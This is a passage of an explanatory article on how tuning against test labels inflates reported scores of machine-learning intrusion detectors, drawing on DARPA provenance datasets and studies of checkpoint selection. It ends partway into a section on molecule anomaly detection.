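# Optimised versus typical results in security machine-learning papers, and fair comparison between detectors

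## What does a published detection score depend on?

Machine-learning detectors in computer security learn from recorded examples to tell attacks from ordinary activity. Researchers have built them for malware, network intrusions, vulnerable source code and other targets. A paper that introduces a detector nearly always reports a score for how well it did this on a particular set of recordings. Other researchers use such scores to rank detectors, and a security team may use them to decide what to install. The score depends on the detector, the recordings, the rule for counting a success, and many settings that the researchers choose. If they choose those settings using the test set's correct answers, the published score partly reflects that tuning. Someone who installs the same software without labelled attacks to tune on usually gets worse results.

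### From recorded activity to alerts

The best measurements of this problem come from provenance-based intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in a graph of activity on a computer. Each node is a process, a file or a network connection, and each edge is an event that links two nodes, such as a web server reading a configuration file. Operating systems can log these events as they happen. The documentation of PIDSMaker, an open-source framework that runs published detectors of this kind in one codebase, describes how they work. Researchers train a model only on benign activity, often to predict the type of each event (a read, a write, a connection) from the two nodes it links. The model learns to predict ordinary events well, so researchers run it on new activity and treat its prediction errors as signs of a possible attack. A node's anomaly score might be the largest error among its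 events, and any node whose score is above a threshold raises an alert.

This procedure is attractive because it needs no labelled attacks, and real attacks are rare and new ones differ from old ones. But the model is trained to predict benign data, while its users want it to detect attacks. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, note that the prediction error on benign data can keep falling after detection has peaked. Benign error alone is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training.

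Most of the evidence comes from a small set of recordings from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which staged attacks on monitored machines. PIDSMaker's *Datasets* page lists thirteen datasets with 24 attacks in total, and six of the datasets contain only one attack. Five datasets come from Engagement 3 (E3), an exercise in April 2018, with three attacks each in CADETS and TRACE, two each in THEIA and FIVEDIRECTIONS, and one in CLEARSCOPE. Five more come from Engagement 5 (E5) in May 2019, with four attacks in FIVEDIRECTIONS, two each in CADETS and CLEARSCOPE, and one each in THEIA and TRACE. The last three, from a programme called OpTC, each cover one Windows machine and one attack. In CADETS E3 the attackers broke into the same web server three times, for 49, 40 and 13 minutes, and in THEIA E3 they got in twice through the Firefox browser.

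### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose an invented detector examines 10,000 items, of which 50 belong to an attack, and raises 60 alerts.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack items | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Benign items | 30 | 9,920 | 9,950 |

Suppose a detector raises 60 alerts on a test set of 50 attack items and 9,950 benign items, and 30 of those alerts are correct. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 30 of 60, or 0.50. Its recall, the share of attack items it catches, is 30 of 50, or 0.60. Its false-positive rate, the share of benign items that trigger an alert, is 30 of 9,950, or about 0.3%. Half the alerts are false despite this low rate because benign items outnumber attack items by about 200 to one.

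All of these measures change with the threshold. AUROC does not, because it depends only on the order of the anomaly scores. It is the probability that a random attack item scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It can be misleading when attacks are rare. In CADETS E3, one careful set of labels marks 46 attack nodes among 357,173. Even with an AUROC of 0.999, about 357 benign nodes would rank above an attack node on average.

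Detectors with similarly high AUROCs can also differ greatly in how much they detect at a given false-positive rate. Arp, Quiring and colleagues retrained VulDeePecker, a neural network that detects vulnerabilities in source code, and compared it with a simple linear classifier on the same data (*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, 2022). The neural network had an AUROC of 0.984 and the linear classifier 0.986, but at a false-positive rate of 2.9%, the neural network found 82% of the vulnerable snippets and the linear classifier 96%.

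Much of the recent work on provenance detectors uses a measure called attack detection precision (ADP). *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it on the reasoning that an analyst needs at least one reliable alert per attack and can work outwards from there. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) explains that ADP is calculated by going down the list of items from the highest score, noting the largest share of attacks found at each level of precision, and taking the area under that curve.

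For example, suppose there are three attacks, A, B and C, and a detector's five top-ranked items are, in order, one from A, one from B, two benign items and one from C, with only benign items below. After two items, precision is 1 and two of the three attacks have been detected. After five items, precision is 0.6 and all three have been detected. If the curve plots, for each precision, the largest share of attacks detected at that precision or better, the area under it (ADP) is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.87. If the item from C had ranked third, ADP would have been 1.

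A shift of two places in a ranking of hundreds of thousands of nodes changed the score by 0.13. The effect is larger with a single attack. If one benign node takes first place from the attack's best-ranked node, and no other attack node follows closely, ADP drops from 1 to 0.5. Guerra and colleagues note that a detector can get a perfect score by ranking one node per attack at the top and the rest far down, which helps raise an alarm but does little to help reconstruct what the intruder did. ADP also uses the ranking of the whole test period, so it does not measure how many alerts an operator will get per day.

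None of these measures can be calculated until someone has decided which items belong to an attack. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, report that a manual check of the DARPA recordings left between 41 and 123 malicious nodes per dataset, where earlier work had labelled thousands. The rule for counting hits matters as much. ThreaTrace, a detector from 2021, raised 994 alerts on CADETS E3. Moon and colleagues found that only seven of them fell on nodes that ThreaTrace's own labels mark as attacks, a precision of 0.007. ThreaTrace's scoring rule, however, also credits detections within two steps of a labelled node in the graph, which gives a precision of 0.938, with 12,847 "true positives" from the same 994 alerts. Any attempt to measure the effect of tuning therefore has to keep the labels and the counting rule fixed, because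 changing either can also change the score.

### Data splits and the choices behind a score

Researchers split their recordings into training, validation and test data to imitate installing a detector and then facing later attacks. The model learns from the training data. Researchers use the separate validation data to choose among versions of the detector and to set its threshold. The test data represent future activity, so they should be the latest recordings. For the DARPA recordings, PIDSMaker assigns whole days to each part. The training and validation days contain only benign activity, and the test days contain both benign activity and attacks.

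Because the validation days contain no attacks, a researcher cannot compute recall or ADP on them, and the only labelled attacks available are in the test data. Guerra and colleagues moved some of the E3 attacks into the validation data, which they used to choose when to stop training. They set the threshold at the highest anomaly score in the benign validation activity. Some datasets contain too few attacks to split this way. Moon and colleagues used either the model from the end of training or the version with the lowest error on benign validation data, and they warn that neither rule guarantees a good detector.

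A detector's configuration consists of its hyperparameters, checkpoint, seed and threshold, and changing any one of them can change its score. Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher picks and the model does not learn in training. *PIDSMaker* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) prints part of the settings file for Orthrus, a detector built on a neural network that follows the graph through time. The file sets which attributes of a process or file the model receives, how many numbers represent each piece of text (128), how fast training adjusts the model (a learning rate of 0.00001), the width of the network and the rule for the threshold. The checkpoint is the state of the model saved at one point in training, and the seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The threshold may follow from a rule or be a fixed number. *Accelerating Provenance-based Intrusion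 Detection Research with PIDSMaker* (Bilot, 2026) lists eight detectors, three of which use a fixed number.

One detector can get many different scores on the same dataset, depending on its settings, random seed and checkpoint. The sample search that accompanies PIDSMaker tries two learning rates with four network widths, for eight combinations. To measure how much results vary, the framework repeats a run five times by default. Moon and colleagues evaluated seven checkpoints per run in their main experiment. Eight combinations, five seeds and seven checkpoints would give 280 scores, before any threshold tuning. The number of configurations tried is the tuning budget, and a paper might report only one of the results. PIDSMaker also scores the checkpoint from every pass through the training data on the test set and logs more than thirty measures for each, so researchers can see test results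 while making these choices.

### Three scores for one detector

A hypothetical detector has one hyperparameter, the learning rate, and the researcher trains it once at each of four values. Its validation data happen to contain a few labelled attacks, so ADP can be computed on both the validation and test sets.

| Learning rate | ADP on validation data | ADP on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
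| 0.001 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 0.0001 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 0.00001 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

A researcher who picks the configuration with the highest score in the test column, among those tried, reports 0.82. This is the optimised result. Choosing this way is test-label selection, because calculating ADP on the test data requires the test labels.

A more careful researcher looks only at the validation column, chooses a learning rate of 0.001 and reports 0.61. The difference of 0.21 is the selection inflation in this example, the part of the score that comes from using the test labels to make the choice. It arises because the highest of several varying scores is usually partly due to luck.

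The 0.61 still comes from one training run. Suppose the careful researcher trains four more times at 0.001 with new seeds and gets 0.38, 0.47, 0.52 and 0.70. The median of the five runs, 0.52, is the typical result, which someone following the same recipe without access to the test labels might reasonably expect. With other seeds, the median could just as easily have been above 0.61. A reader who sees only the one run can't tell whether its score is above or below the typical result.

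The same code, trained on the same recordings, has now produced scores of 0.82, 0.61 and 0.52, and a paper could report any of them as "ADP". These figures are made up, so they don't show how large the gap is in real detectors, or whether it is large enough to change which of two detectors looks better.

### How often papers fall into the trap

The usual starting point is a review by Arp and colleagues of 30 machine-learning papers from the four leading security conferences. Six papers dealt with malware detection, four with network intrusion, and the rest with topics ranging from vulnerable code to online scams. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common mistakes, and a third was available to settle disputes. Before any disputes were settled, the two reviewers' agreement was 0.832, on a scale where values above 0.8 count as reliable.

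Three of the ten mistakes concern tuning and comparison. Data snooping means that the model benefits from information nobody would have in practice, for instance because the researchers tried out ideas on the test data or included later recordings in the training set. Biased parameter selection is a form of data snooping in which the final settings depend on the test set. An inappropriate baseline means that the paper compares the new method with too few alternatives, or with none.

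| Out of 30 papers | Present | Partly present | Unclear from the text | Not present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data snooping | 17 (57%) | 5 | 4 (13%) | 4 |
| Biased parameter selection | 3 (10%) | 2 | 16 (53%) | 9 |
| Inappropriate baselines | 6 (20%) | 2 | 1 (3%) | 21 |

Data snooping affected at least 22 of the 30 papers. The 10% figure for biased parameter selection, which means tuning on the test data, is easier to misread. The reviewers could not tell whether 16 of the papers had this problem, typically because the text did not describe the hyperparameters or how the researchers had tuned them, and they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure. Of the 14 papers they could judge, five had the problem at least in part. The share among all 30 could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if all the unclear papers were clean, to 70%, if none were. The study doesn't establish how often researchers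 tuned on the test data, but it does show that most of these papers gave readers no way to check.

The criterion for baselines covers only whether a paper made suitable comparisons, not whether it tuned the rival methods as much as its own. The 21 papers that meet it make this row look the most reassuring, but they may still have compared a heavily tuned new system with untuned baselines, which Bilot and Pasquier list among the common failings of provenance research.

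Even the narrower fault can undermine a paper's conclusions. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, a network intrusion detector that combines thirteen small neural networks, with a rule based only on how many packets pass in ten seconds. On a recording of the Mirai malware spreading through household devices, the rule reached an AUROC of 0.998 and Kitsune 0.968. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune 88.2%. The infection was so conspicuous in that recording that the result is weak evidence about Mirai in the wild, but it does undercut the original case for the more complicated detector.

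These figures come from papers dated 2011 to 2020, according to *Taking the Red Pill* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2023). *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) republished the study with the same percentages. The 30 papers were not a random sample, because the reviewers picked papers that used machine learning prominently. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 of the researchers under review, and 49 replied. All 49 accepted that their own paper might suffer from at least one of the ten mistakes, and 62% thought biased parameter selection was easy to avoid.

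More recent evidence suggests that tuning on test data persists. Moon and colleagues read the released code of nine provenance detectors and found that four use test labels to choose a model, checkpoint or threshold. Orthrus and Velox, both published in 2025, pick the checkpoint by its score on the test data. ThreaTrace uses test precision and recall to decide which models to keep. MAGIC, from 2024, sets its threshold from results on the test data, although its paper describes a threshold set by the false-positive rate on benign activity. Moon and colleagues found no such use of test labels in four other detectors. The ninth, Kairos, has unexplained cutoffs written into its code, and they did not guess where these came from. Nine implementations are not enough to estimate a rate for the whole field, but reading code settled eight of the nine cases, whereas Arp's reviewers, who read papers,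 could not judge sixteen of thirty.

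## Why does reporting the best of many runs raise the score?

Moon and colleagues found that the code of four provenance detectors used test labels to choose a configuration. This raises the reported score even when every candidate is equally good, because scores vary by chance and the highest is usually a lucky one. The size of the rise depends mainly on how many candidates the researcher tried and how widely their scores vary.

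### The parts of an observed score

One can write the score of a single training run as a sum:

observed score = true quality + test-set chance + seed chance

The true quality is the average score that the configuration would get over many fresh test sets of the same kind and many seeds. The test-set chance is positive when the attacks in this test suit the model and negative when they don't. The seed chance arises because one training run produces a somewhat better or worse model than the next. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) uses a similar sum, in which a model's accuracy on a data set is its accuracy on all data of that kind plus a bias specific to that data set.

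Both chance terms average zero, so if a researcher fixes one configuration in advance, runs it once and reports the result, the score may be far off but is not systematically too high. If the researcher instead runs several configurations and keeps the highest-scoring one, the reported score is systematically too high, because a high score can come from good luck as well as high quality.

### The best of several equal configurations

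In the extreme case, all the configurations have the same true quality. The best of n independent scores is below a given value only if all n scores are, so the probability of this is the probability for a single score raised to the power n. If a single score is as likely to be too high as too low, the best of five is too low with probability (1/2)^5, or about 3%, and too high the other 97% of the time. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006), a cancer-research paper, makes this argument about the lowest of several error rates.

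To get the size of the excess, one has to assume something about how the scores vary. For independent, normally distributed scores, the expected best of n is the mean plus the standard deviation times a constant that depends only on n. The constant is 1.163 for five runs, 1.867 for 20 and 2.508 for 100. With a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, this gives:

| Runs tried | Expected best score | Chance that the best reaches 0.90 |
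|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.858 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.893 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.925 | 90% |

Most of the rise comes early. The first five runs add 0.058, while going from 20 runs to 100 adds only 0.032, so even a modest search produces a good part of the inflation. There is also no natural number of runs at which to stop. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, point out that "best performance" has no definite meaning unless one states the number of runs.

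Varma and Simon checked the effect on random data with no difference between the two classes, where any classifier has a true error of 50%. They generated at least 1,000 data sets, each with 40 samples split evenly between the classes and 6,000 measurements per sample. They tuned one setting of a classifier by cross-validation, which means holding out each part of the data in turn, training on the rest, and averaging the error over the held-out parts. The lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8%, and it was below 30% in 18.5% of the data sets. On 20,000 fresh samples, the tuned classifiers had an error of about 50%. A second type of classifier gave a tuned error of 41.7%.

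Their remedy was nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole tuning procedure inside each fold and scores the result only on samples not used for tuning. This gave an average error of 54.2%, slightly too pessimistic because each classifier was trained on one fewer sample. Most of the false improvement therefore came from using the same samples to choose the setting and to report its error.

### Correlated runs and the ceiling at 1.0

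The table assumes independent scores, but scores from real runs are rarely independent. All the configurations face the same test set, so an easy test set raises all their scores together. Only chance variation that differs between runs can raise the best score above the average. If every pair of scores has a correlation r, the excess of the best over the average is multiplied by √(1 − r). For 20 runs, the expected best drops from 0.893 to 0.866 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.830 at 0.9.

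If the 280 scores from eight hyperparameter combinations, five seeds and seven checkpoints were independent, their expected best would be about 0.94. But neighbouring checkpoints of one training run share most of what the model has learned, so the 280 scores behave like a smaller number of independent ones. How much smaller depends on the detector, because some detectors change so much between checkpoints that each checkpoint is nearly a new draw.

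A guided search can also raise the best score more than independent draws can. A researcher who uses the test results to adjust the next trial moves towards settings that score well on that particular test set. Fregonara and colleagues sampled settings at random, which they list as a limitation, and they expect that methods that learn from earlier trials could inflate scores further.

The ceiling at 1.0 hardly matters in the example, since it lies four standard deviations above the mean and only about one run in 30,000 would exceed it. It matters a lot when scores vary more. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the formula gives an expected best of 1.17 for 20 runs, which is impossible for ADP. If every score above 1 is counted as 1, about 16% of runs are perfect and the best of 20 is perfect 97% of the time. The ceiling limits the inflation to the distance between the average and 1.0, but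 it also hides differences, because two detectors with quite different averages can both reach 1.00 after enough runs.

Scores can bunch up well below 1.0 too. Bajgar and colleagues trained a reading-comprehension model 197 times with random hyperparameters and chose the best run by validation accuracy. The expected test accuracy of the chosen run was 61.3% with one run, 63.3% with five and 63.5% with 20. Normally distributed scores would have gained more between five and 20 runs, but these had a long tail of bad runs and few exceptionally good ones. The normal table therefore helps explain why the best score rises with more runs, but it is a poor way to correct a particular published score.

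### How much of the gain is real

Some configurations are usually better than others, and tuning is meant to find them, so the highest score reflects some real improvement as well as luck. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, each of the three parts of the score contributes to the excess in proportion to its variance (its squared standard deviation).

Suppose that in the example above, differences in true quality account for 30% of the variance, the seed for 20% and the test set for 50% (invented figures). A researcher tries 20 runs and reports the best.

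| Measurement | Expected score |
|---|---|
| The best run on the test data that selected it | 0.893 |
| The same trained model on new attacks of the same kind | 0.847 |
| The same settings, trained again with a new seed, on new attacks | 0.828 |
| A configuration picked at random from those tried | 0.800 |

The gain of 0.028 from better settings carries over to anyone who uses them. The next 0.019 comes from one trained model, so it helps only people who install that model without retraining it. The remaining 0.047 or so is selection inflation and disappears on other data.

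Bajgar and colleagues show how to estimate the real share from a researcher's own runs. If the researcher picks the run with the best validation score, its expected test score is the mean plus ρ times the standard deviation times the constant for n, where ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores across the runs. If the researcher picks by test score instead, the formula has no ρ. So roughly a fraction ρ of the apparent gain is real, and the rest is luck.

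When they kept the hyperparameters fixed and changed only random factors such as the seed, this correlation was 0.10 for one model and 0.18 for the other, so 80% to 90% of the benefit of picking the best seed would vanish on other data. When they also varied the hyperparameters of the reading-comprehension model, the correlation rose to 0.83. These results suggest that searching over hyperparameters can find real improvements, while picking the best seed mostly selects lucky runs. Two models from other fields aren't enough to establish this for intrusion detectors.

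Tuning can make a model worse while its measured score improves. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier on each by cross-validation. The cross-validated error fell throughout, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because the later adjustments fitted chance patterns in the sample.

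They found the same pattern on real data. They compared a classifier with one scale setting for all input features to a more flexible version with a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version can always reproduce the simple one, so its best achievable performance can't be lower. Yet the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of thirteen benchmarks, and the flexible version won on only one, because the extra settings gave the search more ways to fit noise. On a heart-disease data set, the flexible version scored better on the tuning criterion (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but had a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%).

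Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, studied anomaly detectors that flag unusual whole graphs, such as molecules. They used the labels of half of the test graphs to pick a checkpoint, then measured its performance on the held-out graphs. About half of the gain over the final checkpoint came from choosing and reporting on the same graphs. The rest of the gain remained on the held-out graphs, but a user without labelled anomalies can't get it, because finding the better checkpoint required labels.

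In provenance detection, average ADP fell by 0.16 to 0.33 when Moon and colleagues stopped using test labels to select checkpoints in the four configurations they examined most closely. To test whether the gain from using test labels came from a stopping point that worked better across runs, they chose each run's checkpoint by the average test ADP of the other 39 runs. This gave an average ADP within 0.04 of the final checkpoint's, so nearly all of the gain was specific to the individual run. That suggests luck, but some of the selected checkpoints may have been better models. Distinguishing luck from better models would require a second set of attacks from the same machine.

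### Why two or three attacks leave more room for luck

Chance in the test set affects the score less as the test set grows. Suppose every configuration catches any given attack with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others, and the score is the share of attacks caught. All configurations then have the same true quality, 0.60.

| Attacks in the test | Standard deviation of one score | Chance that one configuration catches all | Chance that at least one of 20 does | Expected best of 20 |
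|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 36% | over 99.9% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 22% | 99% | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.05 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.69 |

With three attacks in the test set, a researcher who tries 20 mediocre configurations is almost certain to find one that appears perfect. With 100 attacks, the best score among the 20 is still too high, but only by about 0.09.

ADP rises and falls with the share of attacks detected, and a DARPA recording rarely contains more than three attacks, so the test is small despite its many nodes. The attacks may also not be independent. In CADETS E3, a configuration that catches one of the three attacks on the web server is more likely to catch the others, so the three provide less evidence than three independent tests would.

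Evidence from other fields fits this account. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks, with eight model designs per task. In each run they tried 30 random configurations, picked the one with the highest validation accuracy and the one with the highest test accuracy, and compared their test accuracies. They did 30 runs for each design, with new data splits each time.

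| Task | Labelled examples to split | Average inflation over the eight designs (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 9,594 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 4,076 | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 2,767 | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.8 |

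The inflation is largest on the tasks with the fewest examples, but the tasks also differ in difficulty, so size is probably not the only cause. In 35 of the 40 combinations of task and design, the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, and Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set does less harm than textbooks suggest. That seems right for tasks like theirs, with thousands of labelled examples and a short random search, but it is little reassurance for a test with only two attacks.

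They also tested the configurations chosen for CIFAR-10 on a separate set of 2,000 similar images. On these images, the configurations picked by test accuracy did not beat those picked by validation accuracy by more than the noise between runs. This would be expected if the gain were specific to the original test set, but a gap of 0.1 points would be hard to detect with only 2,000 images.

### Two identical methods with different numbers of trials

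Suppose two research groups study the same detector under different names. One group trains it 50 times and reports the best score. The other trains it once, as a baseline, and reports that score. If scores have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected reported scores are 0.912 for the first group and 0.80 for the second. A paper comparing them would report an improvement of 0.11, even though the two methods are identical.

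When one version of a method gets 50 trials and an identical version gets one, each of the 51 independent runs is equally likely to be the best, so the version with 50 trials wins 98% of the time. This figure doesn't depend on scores being normally distributed. Even a method whose true quality is 0.05 lower would have an expected best of 0.862 after 50 trials, well above the better method's expected score from a single run.

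Giving each detector the same number of tuning trials removes only part of the problem, because the gap between the best and average scores also depends on how much the scores vary. If two detectors each get 20 trials and average 0.80, but one has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the other 0.08, their expected best scores are about 0.84 and 0.95. A security team would presumably prefer the steadier detector, but reporting the best run favours the other. In Cawley and Talbot's experiments, evaluations that reused the tuning data showed the same bias, favouring the methods most prone to over-fitting.

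### Expected best score against tuning budget

One response is to report how the best score depends on the number of trials. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposed plotting this as a curve for language processing. The horizontal axis shows the number of random hyperparameter trials, and the vertical axis shows the expected best validation score from that many trials. Researchers can calculate the whole curve from trials they have already run, without extra training.

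Their example compares two classifiers that sort sentences into five grades of sentiment, with 50 trials each. The neural network's best run reaches 40.5% validation accuracy, against 39.8% for the best run of logistic regression, a much simpler method. The curves show logistic regression ahead up to about 10 trials and the neural network ahead after that, so the better choice depends on how much tuning the reader can do. If the spread of scores is known, a reader can also estimate how many trials were run to get a published score.

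The same paper has a rule for comparing methods with unequal budgets. If the method with the smaller budget wins, more tuning for it would not change the result. A win for the method with the larger budget is inconclusive, because it could come from the method, the budget or both. The number of trials is an imperfect measure of effort, though, because a researcher who knows a method well starts with a better range of settings, and one trial may take far more computation for one method than for another.

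Drawing the curve requires estimating the expected best of n scores from a limited set of B trials. The original method averages the best score over all possible draws of n from the B observed scores, with replacement, so the same run can come up twice. For example, with four validation scores of 0.49, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.66 and a budget of two, this average is 0.619. Drawing without replacement, so that the two scores always come from different runs, gives 0.630.

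Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the first estimate is too low on average and the second is unbiased. In one simulation with 25 trials, the bias made the averaged curves put the weaker of two document classifiers ahead at budgets of 20 to 25. The paper also tested 95% confidence intervals made by resampling the observed scores. At a budget of 20 out of 50 trials, the intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) makes a smaller correction, restating the derivation because of inaccuracies in the original equation.

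Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) then recommended the original, biased estimator in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, after comparing it with the unbiased one and a third of their own. In simulations with 30 trials, the unbiased estimator varied the most from one set of trials to the next, and the original had the smallest average squared error. They also took 100 real trials each of a stronger and a weaker text classifier, repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 of them, and counted how often each estimator ranked the weaker classifier higher. The unbiased estimator made this mistake most often.

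The unbiased estimator did worst, which is less surprising than it sounds because the comparison used the full budget, where the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed. At that budget, using the estimator is the same as the ordinary practice of comparing best runs. The choice between estimators matters most near the full budget, and with 100 trials the three curves were very similar. A researcher can avoid most of the dispute by running many more trials than the largest budget shown on the curve.

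None of these estimators recovers the true quality of the best configuration, which differs from the expected best score. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) states that no unbiased estimator of that true quality exists when each candidate has only noisy scores. Fresh data can still give an unbiased score for the one configuration the researcher chose.

The curve also requires labelled attacks in the validation data, and the usual split of the DARPA recordings has none there. With that split, a researcher could draw a curve of ADP only from test scores, so part of its rise would be selection inflation. Guerra and colleagues moved some attacks into the validation data, but this leaves even fewer in the test data. With so few attacks in both sets, the validation scores are a noisy guide to which configuration is best.

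## How far do scores fall when the test labels are not used for selection?

Researchers can measure selection inflation directly by saving each model at several points during training and choosing among the saved checkpoints in two ways. One rule picks the checkpoint with the highest test score, and the other picks without using the attack labels. Both rules choose from the same checkpoints, so the seeds, features and data are identical, and the difference in average score comes from the selection rule alone. The first rule always scores at least as high as the second, so only the size of the difference needs measuring.

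### Forty trained models per configuration

Moon and colleagues ran this experiment in PIDSMaker with Orthrus and Velox, a simpler detector that uses a linear layer where Orthrus has a graph network. Both detectors used word2vec, a standard method, to turn file paths and similar text into vectors. The researchers trained each detector 40 times on CADETS E3 and 40 times on THEIA E3, varying the word2vec seed, which gave 160 models in four configurations. They used a repaired version of Velox because the released code leaked information about how many events each node takes part in. They trained each model for 12 passes through the training data and scored it after passes 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12.

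The table gives the mean ADP of the same forty models under four rules. Only the first two rules use test labels.

| Configuration | Best test ADP for each model | Pass that suited the other 39 models | Final pass | Lowest error on benign validation data | Drop from best test ADP to final pass (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, CADETS E3 | 0.526 | 0.257 | 0.280 | 0.297 | 0.245 (0.178 to 0.323) |
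| Velox, CADETS E3 | 0.334 | 0.217 | 0.179 | 0.168 | 0.155 (0.108 to 0.201) |
| Orthrus, THEIA E3 | 0.565 | 0.311 | 0.274 | 0.277 | 0.292 (0.218 to 0.369) |
| Velox, THEIA E3 | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.423 | 0.447 | 0.331 (0.239 to 0.426) |

Each configuration's score fell by 0.16 to 0.33, which is 44% to 52% of its test-selected score. Choosing the checkpoint by its error on benign validation data gave similar drops of 0.17 to 0.31, so the result does not depend on the final pass being an unusually poor choice. However, the benign-validation rule picked the first checkpoint for seven of the forty Orthrus models on CADETS.

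Moon and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling the forty paired differences 2,000 times. The intervals show how much the average drop depends on which seeds were drawn. They don't cover other machines or attacks, and the two recordings contain only five attacks in total. The final-pass scores may still be somewhat optimistic, because the experiment took its hyperparameters and number of passes from PIDSMaker, and nobody has established how those settings were originally chosen.

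The drop in ADP may be easier to picture as a fall in the number of attack nodes among the 100 top-ranked nodes, which an analyst might actually read. For Velox on THEIA, that number fell from about 19 at the test-selected checkpoint to about 10 at the final pass. For Orthrus on CADETS, it fell from about 10 to about 7. In the other two configurations the loss was about one node in 100, and for Velox on CADETS the interval includes zero. These losses also depend on the labels. When the researchers kept the chosen checkpoints but replaced Orthrus's labels with ThreaTrace's much longer list, the loss for Velox on THEIA shrank from nine nodes in 100 to less than one. A large drop in ADP therefore need not mean an equally large drop in every measure an operator cares about.

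### Overtraining or a different lucky pass for each model

Perhaps 12 passes are too many, and every model is at its best after, say, four. Readers could then get the same gain if the paper recommended stopping there.

Moon and colleagues used a cross-member check, which chooses each model's pass using the other 39 models. Compared with using the final pass, this changed the mean score on CADETS by −0.02 for Orthrus and +0.04 for Velox, and on THEIA by +0.04 for Orthrus and 0.00 for Velox. Picking the best pass separately for each model scored 0.12 to 0.33 higher than the cross-member check.

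So the models peak at different times, and no instruction about when to stop training would have let a reader reproduce the higher scores. The rule based on the other 39 models even had access to the same attacks and labels. Someone training a forty-first model would have no better way to choose when to stop, unless they had labelled attacks of their own.

Luck could also plausibly explain the size of the drop. If the seven checkpoints of a model were equally good and their scores varied independently and normally, the best of the seven would on average score 1.35 standard deviations above the mean. A drop of 0.16 to 0.33 would then need a standard deviation of roughly 0.11 to 0.24 between checkpoints. ADP can lose half its value when one benign node overtakes a single attack, so swings of that size would not be surprising. This is only a rough check, since ADP is far from normally distributed.

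### A median drop of 0.03 across thirty configurations

The four configurations above have the most models, but they are not representative. Moon and colleagues also applied the same rules to nine families of detectors, one of them in two variants, on CADETS, THEIA and CLEARSCOPE from E3. Most of these 30 configurations had only five trained models. Mean ADP was lower at the final pass than at the test-selected checkpoint in 26 of them, and the median drop was 0.032, about a tenth of the largest drop in the table. With the benign-validation rule, the mean was lower than at the test-selected checkpoint in 27.

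It would therefore be wrong to subtract 0.16 to 0.33 from any published ADP. The median is also misleading, because many of these detectors scored too low to fall much. Going by the rounded means, half of the 30 configurations scored below 0.10 even when test labels were used for selection. MAGIC and ThreaTrace, for example, stayed at or near zero on most machines under any selection rule, though the ThreaTrace result reflects a faulty reimplementation that raised an alert on every node. Among the 15 configurations that reached 0.10, the median drop was about 0.21.

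Some of the drops with five models were as large as those with forty. Kairos fell from 0.50 to 0.15 on CLEARSCOPE, and NodLink from 0.59 to 0.32 on CADETS. OCR-APT kept its 0.69 on CADETS, but its training procedure uses attack labels in other ways, so this result does not show that a label-free detector can avoid such a drop.

The number of attacks may also matter. One of the CADETS test days comes before some of the training days. Removing that day to put the data in the right order also removed one of the three attacks, and the drop for Orthrus grew to 0.40 (from 0.72 to 0.32 over ten models). A test with fewer attacks should leave more room for luck, but this comparison changes both the order of the days and the mix of attacks, so it can't isolate the cause.

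### The same experiment on molecules

A DARPA recording has too few attacks for a researcher to choose a checkpoint on half of them and report results on the rest. Lu and Yan studied a task where that is possible. The detectors learn only from normal graphs and then judge whole graphs, mostly molecules and proteins plus two collections of social networks. Lu and Yan ran 12 detectors from UB-GOLD, a shared benchmark for this task, on nine datasets with five data splits each.

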